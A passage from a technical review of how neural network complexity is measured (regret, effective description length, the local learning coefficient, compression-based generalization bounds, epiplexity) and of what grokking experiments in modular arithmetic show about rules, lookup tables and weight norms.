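Among networks that fit the training data equally well, a high regret is a warning sign, since it suggests that a network had to absorb a lot of information to do so. EDL measures how much reusable information training added. Neither is enough to identify a rule. A regret of 20 could also come from a learner that needed all ten labels to work out a harder rule, and an EDL of zero could come from a network with nothing left to learn. Reporting both measures would distinguish the two explanations for the regret, and the value of L_preq would distinguish the two for the EDL.

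### How well regret predicts the generalization gap

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, weight decay and batch size. They divided each subset into up to 40 blocks, trained on all the blocks up to a given point, and recorded the code length of the next block. Among the networks that fitted their training data well, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap measured in loss and 0.08 with the gap measured in errors. Correlations also exceeded 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of those networks had negative regret, but they had fitted less than a quarter of their training data.

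Part of this correlation is built in, because regret per label equals the generalization gap plus EDL per label. The result is still useful because regret can be computed without a separate test set, since each new block serves as test data before the network trains on it.

Yang and colleagues also prove that expected regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. If the training procedure is deterministic, this length is the average number of bits needed to tell someone the trained weights when they already know the inputs, the procedure and how likely each label is for each input, but not the actual labels. In modular addition, the inputs determine the labels, so this person could work out the weights without further information. The description length is then zero whether the network has learned a rule or a table, which makes the theorem uninformative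 for exact rules of this kind.

The theorem also requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as an observer could infer for them from the weights alone. Yang and colleagues say that this condition can fail when a network underfits, and also when it memorizes so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels. They couldn't check the condition directly, so the theorem is least secure for the networks that most resemble lookup tables. The theorem does give a guarantee on test error, but at 95 per cent confidence the guarantee multiplies expected regret by 40, so the correlations are the more practical evidence.

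### What EDL counts as learning

Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to show how EDL behaves. If the labels are random, training doesn't help predict fresh ones, so L_preq and n × L_test are equal on average and EDL is zero. EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the network worse on fresh data. Training for too long can break this condition. A negative EDL then indicates that the final network predicts fresh labels worse than its earlier versions did on average.

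A single yes-or-no label can contribute more than one bit to EDL. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to 1,024 possible rules, and only one of them predicts the label that arrives. The learner gave that label a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits. The learner now knows the rule, and encoding new labels takes no bits, so EDL is 10 bits. The one-bit maximum that Donoway and colleagues give for such a label holds only if the learner had considered yes and no equally likely. Under the learner's own probabilities, labels this surprising are rare, so the average label still contributes at most one bit.

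Another of their models describes a task made up of many separate pieces. If there are 100 pieces and each example shows one at random, the learner needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. EDL grows fastest as the learner gets close to having seen every piece, and examples after that add little.

This model also shows why a high EDL isn't evidence of a rule. Suppose the pieces are 100 unrelated questions, each with four possible answers, and the test repeats the same questions. With a lookup table, encoding an answer takes 2 bits the first time its question appears and none after that. The complete table answers every test question correctly, so its EDL is 200 bits, compared with 6 for the rule learner above. The memorizer in the earlier example scored zero only because it was evaluated on new inputs. Donoway and colleagues state explicitly that EDL measures better prediction,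 not the mechanism behind it.

EDL also depends on the training procedure and on which parts of the output the experimenter scores. A model that has to write "The answer is" before each answer will quickly learn the phrase, and this can hide how slowly it learns the answers. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answers. EDL averages over the test data, so what a model learns about rare inputs adds little to it.

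### How much precision the weights need

Another way to measure complexity is to ask how far the weights can move before the network gets worse. If a wide range of settings works equally well, a few bits are enough to specify one of them. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes this precise. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained network whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

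V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

ignoring a slower logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Specifying a setting that is good enough takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so a larger λ means a more complex solution.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. If its excess loss is a² + b², the settings with excess loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is 1. If the excess loss is a², b can take any value in its range, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. At a tolerance of ε = 1/256, specifying a setting in the disc takes about 8 bits, and specifying one in the strip takes about 4. In standard statistical models, every parameter matters and λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, λ can be much lower because many changes to the weights have no effect on the output.

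Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected this coefficient to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that some two-part code for n independent examples is only about λ log n longer than a code built from the true probabilities, provided n is large and the model can represent the source of the examples exactly. Classical theory gives the same formula with half the parameter count in place of λ.

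Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Urdshals and colleagues did this for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. They also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed increased almost linearly with its estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

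This agreement suggests that both methods measure a real property of the weights. But the estimates depend on the sampling settings, and Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between the estimated and true values. The coefficient λ also rose during training. A language model needs more information as it learns, whether it is storing facts or acquiring rules, so a rising λ alone does not indicate memorization.

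### From a short description to a limit on errors

A short description limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. DeMoss and colleagues give a bound of this kind from earlier work by Lotfi and colleagues (2024). With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here h is the trained network, R(h) is its expected error rate on new data, R̂(h) is its error rate on n training examples, and K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The logarithms are natural.

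The bound works because there are few short descriptions. A network fixed in advance could do well on the training examples by luck, but the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. Training picks a network after seeing the data, so the bound has to allow for any of the candidates having been lucky. There are at most 2^K candidates with K-bit descriptions, so if K is small compared with n, luck is an unlikely explanation for a good fit.

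Freeborn's training set for addition modulo 113 had about 7,660 pairs. Suppose that a network fits them all and that δ is 0.05. The upper bound on its expected error rate is 7.4 per cent if the 72-bit rule describes the network, but 184 per cent if the shortest available description is the 52,000-bit table of training pairs. A bound above 100 per cent is called vacuous because it rules out no possible error rate. The bound falls below 100 per cent only when the description is shorter than about 15,300 bits, or roughly two bits per training example.

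It is hard to get a useful generalization bound for a real network. DeMoss and colleagues trained their addition networks on about 2,550 pairs, so a useful bound would have required compressing a whole transformer to less than about 640 bytes. All of their bounds were vacuous, even for networks that had generalized perfectly, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network has memorized.

The bound assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same source. A network trained only on numbers below 50 gets no guarantee for larger numbers, however short its description. Researchers must also choose the coding scheme before they see the data, since otherwise they could assign any trained network a one-bit description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a bound obtained by compressing a network applies to the compressed version and may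 not hold for the original.

### Bounds for language models

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this line of work from Zhou and colleagues (2019), who used the code length of compressed networks, to Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who brought in Kolmogorov complexity. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), they did so by restricting training to a small set of adjustable numbers, which made the models extremely compressible. Their first bounds treated each document as an example, and later ones treated each token as an example.

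*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. The previous best bounds came from rounding each weight to about four bits, so the size grew with the number of parameters regardless of what they stored. The prequential code has a different problem with text, because even a perfect model can't predict every word. Alice would have to keep sending bits to encode the randomness of the text long after the model had stopped learning from it.

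Subtracting the final loss, as regret and EDL do, removes most of those bits, but the result is only an estimate of the network's description length, and nobody could rebuild the network from a message of that length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both quantities in the subtraction are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound.

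Requential coding produces such a message in principle. Alice has a teacher model that learns from real text, and Alice and Bob have identical copies of a student model. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text from a shared random seed. Alice chooses one in such a way that her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends Bob only its number. Both then train the student on that batch. The expected cost over the whole of training is approximately

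Σₜ KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ),

where Qₜ is the teacher at step t, Pₜ is the student, and KL is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text using the student's predictions. When the two models agree, a step costs almost nothing. Bob never needs the teacher, and neither the randomness of the text nor the number of parameters adds to the main cost. Actually sending a model this way could be impossibly slow, because Alice might have to search through an astronomical number of candidates. But researchers can calculate the length of the message with about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

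Qiu and colleagues found that language models could be described in about 1 bit per parameter when trained with the best balance of model size and data for a given computing budget. The resulting bounds were tighter than four-bit rounding would have given, even with no loss of accuracy from rounding. They also tightened as models grew, because the description grew more slowly than the training data. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions.

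One bit per parameter is well below the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. For a model with a billion parameters, it still comes to about 125 megabytes, which is enough to hold very large tables. The bounds show that what the model learned carries over to new text from the same source, but not how much of it takes the form of rules.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

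All of these methods look for short descriptions, but a short description may take too long to use. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that takes this into account. It considers only programs that run within a time limit T, and finds the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected cost of encoding the data X with its predictions. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining cost is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer.

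A random-number generator shows why the time limit matters. A good generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is low, because a short program can reproduce it from the seed. But an observer without the seed can't find the pattern in any reasonable time, so for that observer the output has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

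Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned the simple pattern and had little left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and absorbed a lot of structure. The programs that generate the three datasets are almost the same length, so a network's failure to compress data is weak evidence that no short rule generated it.

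The simpler way to estimate epiplexity is to measure the area under the training-loss curve above the final loss, which is essentially the subtraction used to compute regret and EDL. The more rigorous way is requential coding. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but both mostly rank datasets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity was related to how well models performed on new kinds of task, but they caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it.

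The time limit also changes what counts as the best description. A few lines of code generate everything that happens in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, and an observer with enough time could run them. If time is short, the observer does better to learn about the larger objects that appear on the grid and how they move and collide, which takes a longer description. A network is in a similar position because it has a fixed number of layers to produce each output. The shortest rule may take more steps than those layers allow, in which case the best available mechanism may be a larger one that stores some intermediate results.

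## Does grokking show a network trading a table for a cheaper rule?

Grokking is a good test of these measures of size because a single network seems to switch from a table to a rule while its parameter count and training data stay the same. If the rule is smaller than the table, at least one of these measures should fall during the switch. Most of the evidence comes from small networks learning modular arithmetic, where researchers know the rule and can look for it in the weights.

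### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in the tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations. In the most extreme example, a network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97 got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 training steps. On the withheld equations, it did little better than chance for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same accuracy.

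Scarce data made the delay longer. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with about a quarter of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point of the data added 40 to 50 per cent to the median time needed to generalize. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and withheld equations rose together. Weight decay had the largest effect of the training changes Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. But they used no weight decay in the million-step example, which was meant to show how late generalization can begin, so any explanation that relies on weight decay does not cover this best-known case.

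For some operations, the networks only memorized their training examples. They failed to generalize on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. That formula is hardly longer than the one for addition, so training won't necessarily find a short rule even when one exists.

### The rule in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after grokking. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through them. Its method relies on the fact that going round a circle leads back to the start, just as counting modulo 113 leads back to 0:

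1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of w·a, where w = 2πk/113.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying and combining these values, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.
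4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose it has to add 110 and 5, which gives 2. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 44.6 degrees. The answer 2 scores 1, but the answer 10 scores 0.998, because eight such steps come to almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate the two answers. If all five count equally, 2 gets a total of 5 and 10 gets 1.4.

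Several tests support this account. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of these cosines, the loss on withheld pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. If a stored table still supplied some of the answers, removing everything outside the formula should have made the network perform worse.

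The network has learned a hybrid of a table and a rule. It stores a separate set of sines and cosines for each of the 113 numbers, so this stored part grows in proportion to the modulus, whereas a full table grows with its square. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113, and in which different training settings produced different circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that gives its answer as an image.

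Because Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could track the rule and the memorized answers separately during training. They measured the loss using only the five frequencies, and again with those frequencies removed. The network memorized the training pairs first. It then built the trigonometric circuit gradually, while its accuracy on withheld pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in a final phase, as weight decay removed the memorized part. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorized part had been adding noise that obscured the rule's answers. The network therefore held a table and a rule at the same time, and it shifted from one to the other gradually even though its accuracy rose suddenly.

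### Why the rule can be cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason for the exchange. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_fit measures how well the network fits the training labels, α is the strength of weight decay, and ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower L_fit by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which raise the second term. The cheapest mechanism is therefore the one that produces high scores with a small norm, and Varma and colleagues call such a mechanism efficient.

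When a training pair is added, the rule already gives the right answer, but a memorizing circuit has to change to store the pair, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same scores. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than the rule for a handful of pairs and less efficient for thousands. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size in between. Above that size, training can keep lowering the loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorized part. Generalization is delayed because the network learns to memorize faster than it learns the rule.

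Varma and colleagues first checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables. Both had the right answers for the training inputs, but only one had the right answers for new inputs. The simulation reproduced grokking when that table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. Generalization wasn't delayed when the two strengthened at the same speed, and it never happened when the table with the right answers for new inputs was the less efficient one. So the explanation works for any efficient mechanism that generalizes and strengthens slowly, and only measurements on real networks could show that a rule is such a mechanism.

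Some networks were trained on random labels to measure memorizing on its own. Others, used to measure the rule, were trained on large datasets and got more than 95 per cent of their output from the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the norm needed for a given score rose in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the ones using the rule. Results varied a lot between runs, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than those using the rule.

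The theory also predicts an effect that Varma and colleagues call ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 until every answer was right, and then continued on a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, even though the subset contained no new examples and nothing that contradicted the rule. The threshold was sharp and, as the theory had predicted, its position didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They found the same pattern in other tasks.

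The theory allowed, but didn't require, a mixture near the critical size in which neither mechanism dominates. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs settled at a middling accuracy, and one of these "semi-grokking" networks reached 83 per cent on the test pairs. Many other runs stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more time. The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker than the evidence for ungrokking.

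Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because networks can also grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a built-in bias in the same direction as weight decay, but they did not test this.

### Does the description get shorter?

The question of tables and rules is about how much information the network contains, which efficiency doesn't measure because it concerns the norm. DeMoss and colleagues tracked the amount of information during grokking by simplifying the weights as far as the loss allowed and compressing the result. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell as it began to generalize. Networks trained without any regularization (penalties or noise that discourage complicated solutions) also grew more complex as they memorized, but they stayed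 complex and never generalized during the experiment.

This is the pattern to expect if a network builds up a table and then replaces it with something shorter. But the clearest results come from networks that DeMoss and colleagues had trained to be compressible. Besides weight decay, they added noise to the weights, which prevents the network from storing information in tiny differences. They also penalized the spectral entropy of each grid of weights, given by

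H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ,

where the sᵢ are the grid's singular values (the strengths with which it acts in different directions), scaled to add up to 1. A grid that acts with equal strength in ten directions has an H of log 10, and one that acts in a single direction has an H of 0. Grids with a low H are easier to compress, so the penalty itself pushes the measured complexity down. It doesn't dictate when the fall should come, however, and the fall coincided with generalization.

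The comparison with unregularized networks is also not clear-cut. Power and colleagues' million-step example generalized without weight decay, though it had more training data. The unregularized networks might also have generalized with more data or time, and nobody has reported how their complexity would change if they did.

### Learning speed and model size

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that having room to memorize its training set is not enough for a network to grok. It should be enough if the space needed for storage were the only factor. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the equations for division modulo various primes, with ten runs at each size.

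For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the answers should take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks to master the task had slightly fewer, so they had probably learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had enough room for the list but could still generalize without delay. The networks had to be larger still before all ten runs memorized first and generalized later.

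Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and learning the rule. They timed how long each network took to memorize an equal number of random labels, and how long it took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on withheld equations. The memorizing time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the labels would fill. By their fitted formula, labels that fill half of the capacity take about 3,100 passes through the data to memorize, while labels that fill a tenth take about 37. Making a network larger speeds up memorizing more than it speeds up learning the rule, so beyond a certain size memorizing is faster.

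Consistent grokking began near this crossover. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at about two thirds of the predicted size. Larger primes have more equations, which makes memorizing slower. By extending their curves, Song and Ye predicted that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168 (margin of error 149 to 193). They found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

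In a small network, a table would take up nearly all the capacity and take a long time to fit, so the network learns the rule first and has no table to replace. A large network memorizes so quickly that it has a complete table long before it learns the rule. Learning speed therefore determines whether a network goes through a memorizing stage, while efficiency helps determine which mechanism remains at the end. The measured times for memorizing and for learning the rule aren't fully independent, since a network may do both at once. Tests with deeper networks and different starting weights were inconclusive.

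Varma and colleagues left open why the rule is slower to learn. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by studying a network's final layer separately from its earlier layers. The earlier layers produce an internal representation of the input, which the final layer turns into an answer. In three tasks, including modular addition, the representation improved slowly but steadily while test accuracy seemed stuck. The final layer adapted much faster and fit the training examples before the representation was good enough to support a general solution.

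### Does the parameter norm control grokking?

Researchers disagree about whether a falling weight norm causes grokking or merely accompanies it. The causal view goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Plotted against the norm, the training loss is shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with a large norm can fit its training data but does badly on new data, and it generalizes only once its norm falls to the bottom of the U. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking in tasks with images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Chou and colleagues later concluded that the handwritten-digit example was spurious because the unusual training method had damaged the network's representations early on, which made generalization look delayed.

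*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports results that fit the norm account. Kataria tried 384 combinations of network width, data, learning rate and weight decay. Nearly all the networks generalized when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60 per cent generalized within 150,000 steps when it was 0.1. Doubling the training data cut the time to generalize about fourfold, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Kataria also tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm fell during the delay, to a median of 0.42 times its value at the end of memorization. But weight decay shrinks the norm anyway, so this fall doesn't show what caused the networks to generalize.

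One theory treats the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived the relation

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the two norms are those of the network after memorizing and after generalizing. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, and results from 293 runs largely agreed. The theory also says that there can be no delay unless the norm falls. In a task where the norm rose instead, all 15 runs generalized without one.

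To separate cause from correlation, a group with several of the same members controlled the weight norm directly. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 59 and found that the networks normally generalized when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training, but held the norm fixed after memorization by rescaling all the weights at every step.

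| Norm held at | Compared with the usual value | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 85% | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 100% | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 115% | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 130% | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at all of these norms, so none of them is a threshold. But over most of this range, each 10 per cent increase in the norm roughly doubled the delay before generalization. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, a norm of 71 would have appeared to prevent grokking. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

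In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of each training step relative to the norm of the weights. A step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones, so weight decay could help simply by raising the effective learning rate. They trained transformers on addition modulo 117 and regularly rescaled the weights to keep the norm roughly constant. The networks generalized quickly and consistently, although their norm had not fallen. They could also trigger grokking after several hundred thousand steps by raising the learning rate.

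The experiment with fixed norms suggests that the norm has some effect in those networks beyond changing the effective learning rate. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 reduced the effective learning rate by about 35 per cent, yet the networks took 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate itself eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Possibly, large weights let a network give its memorized answers such high scores that almost no training loss remains to drive further change.

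Layer normalization, an operation in many transformers that rescales the signals between layers, is a problem for both accounts. It can cancel out the effect of larger weights, which makes the total norm a poor guide to what the network computes. Truong and colleagues found that in transformers with layer normalization, the norm at which grokking occurred varied with the training settings, and holding parts of the norm fixed had only a weak effect. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their network and kept the norm constant, the network did not generalize at all until they let the scale settings of the new layers decay.

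Other results show that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. Truong and colleagues, in their review of the dispute, cite two such studies. Golechha reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay and with a rising norm. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour other kinds of simplicity, and found that the norm often grew as the networks generalized. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. They suggest that grokking could occur in any system whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity, and the norm is only one measure of complexity.

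In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's internal signals were spread over the available directions. In all ten runs, the signals became concentrated in fewer directions an average of about 1,000 steps before the network generalized. Mixing the signals to prevent this delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps, even though the researchers rescaled the weights to keep their norm the same as in normal runs. So networks with the same norm can generalize at very different times. However, mixing the signals could also have slowed learning in other ways, and networks without attention showed the same concentration without generalizing.

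The norm strongly affects when grokking happens in networks without layer normalization. It doesn't determine whether a network can generalize, and grokking also happens in cases where the norm has a different effect or none.

### A smaller norm or a shorter description?

Weights with a small norm can require a long description, and weights with a large norm can have a short one. Ten thousand weights, each set at random to 0.01 or −0.01, have a combined norm of only 1 but take 10,000 bits to write down. A single weight of 100 has a norm of 100 but takes only a few bits.

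DeMoss and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why weight decay doesn't guarantee a short description. A positive weight that can be as large as λ, and in which differences smaller than δ don't matter, can hold

I = log₂(λ/δ)

bits. (Here λ is a size, not the strength of weight decay.) Weight decay reduces λ, but halving λ saves only one bit per weight, and the network can still store information in fine differences. In their experiments, weight decay alone left networks more complex than the combination of penalties that also limited precision.

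Ungrokking shows that training doesn't simply find the shortest description. Listing the answers to 11 pairs takes more bits than the 72-bit Python rule, so in Python the rule is the shorter description from 11 pairs on. But Varma and colleagues' networks lost a rule they had already learned when the dataset was below a critical size, which was far larger than 11 pairs and probably over 1,000.

A network can't run Python, though, and the rule is longer in a form that a network can use. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found needs a sine and a cosine at five frequencies for each of 113 numbers, or 1,130 values. At six bits each, these values take about 6,800 bits, as much as a table of 1,000 pairs. On this rough estimate, the description lengths of the rule and the table could cross at about the same number of pairs as their norms do. Ungrokking therefore rules out a preference for the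 shortest possible program, but not a preference for the shortest description in a form that the network can use.

The evidence that the rule has a smaller norm than the table is more direct than the evidence that it has a shorter description. Varma and colleagues measured the norm of each mechanism separately, and weight decay penalizes the norm. Their results apply to networks trained with weight decay on enough data. The evidence for a shorter description comes from compressed, simplified copies of the networks, and it agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found in the weights. DeMoss and colleagues propose that falling complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Nobody has yet tested this by changing a network's description length while keeping its norm and learning speed the same. The evidence so far supports a shorter description as a result of grokking in modular arithmetic,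 but not as its cause.

### Grokking in language models

Much less is known about grokking during pretraining, when a language model learns from a large collection of text. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that reported changes resembling grokking at different times during pretraining. If abilities switch from memorizing to generalizing at different times, the overall loss could fall smoothly even though each one improves suddenly.

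Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect less sudden changes in language models. Modular arithmetic has one solution that needs only small weights but is learned slowly, another that needs larger weights but is learned quickly, and nothing in between. A language model needs many mechanisms for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably vary widely in the weights they need and how quickly they are learned. Without a clear gap between the two kinds of solution, test performance would not jump sharply.

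Varma and colleagues also point to a possible example of weight decay preserving a general mechanism. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. Singh and colleagues found that transformers trained without weight decay gradually stopped relying on induction heads and used information stored in their weights instead, while those trained with weight decay kept using the heads. Varma and colleagues suggest that induction heads survive because they are more efficient than storing the answers, but did not measure the norm of either mechanism.

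## Does the shortest description stay correct beyond the training data?

A short description that fits the training data keeps errors low only on new data from the same source. But people often train a network on short strings or small numbers and hope it will handle longer strings or larger numbers. The true rule would handle these inputs, but other rules may fit the same training data and fail on them. Compactness predicts success on these inputs only if the true rule has a shorter description than every wrong rule that fits the training data.

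### A guarantee for the shortest network

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, proved that if data comes from a simple program, the network with the shortest description that fits the data also gets most new inputs right. Their programs use whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops. Any such program can be written as an ordinary network with a few layers for each statement. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated many times, but the network's description includes the block only once, along with the number of repeats. A program with L statements and V variables, whose values never exceed B, therefore becomes a network with a description length of at most a constant times L³V² log B.

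The rest of the proof, like the error bound for compressed networks, relies on the fact that there are few short descriptions. With enough random examples, it is unlikely that any two networks with short descriptions agree on every example and still disagree on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The network built from the program fits the data, and the shortest network that fits can't be longer than that one. Both are therefore among the short networks, and they almost certainly agree on nearly all inputs. The number of examples needed is

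n = (c L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.

The main example is a program that tests whether a number x is prime by multiplying every pair of numbers from 2 to x and checking whether any product equals x. For numbers up to N, the program has 11 statements, 9 variables and values up to N². The average error of the shortest network that fits n examples is at most a constant times ln N / n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error of about 1/ln N. The bound is lower than that when n is much larger than (ln N)².

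For N = 1,000,000, L³V² ln B is about 3 million, so unless c is well below 1, the theorem requires more examples than there are numbers up to N. The result is more impressive for numbers of up to 100 digits, of which about one in 230 is prime. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would require about 50 billion examples, multiplied by c. That is a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a table of the training examples could not do as well.

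The theorem requires the test numbers to come from the same source as the training numbers. If every training number happens to be composite, the shortest network that fits always outputs "not prime". It classifies other composite numbers correctly but misclassifies every prime, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover numbers above N either. The program works for numbers of any size, but the network built from it repeats its loops a fixed number of times, chosen for inputs up to N. Chatterjee and Sudijono also say that their theorem doesn't apply to networks trained by gradient descent and gives no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search.

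### Training that starts from a perfect network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether different complexity penalties favour the true rule. They started with networks that already solved a task perfectly and continued training them with each penalty. A good penalty should keep the perfect solution or replace it with one that works equally well.

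The tasks used six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules:

- aⁿbⁿ: some number of a's followed by the same number of b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ: the same with a third block of c's
- balanced brackets of one kind
- balanced brackets of two kinds, such as [()]
- nested sums, such as ((1+1)+1)
- a tiny fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

The networks read a string one symbol at a time and gave probabilities for the next symbol. A perfect network had to match the true probabilities, which is stricter than predicting the most likely symbol.

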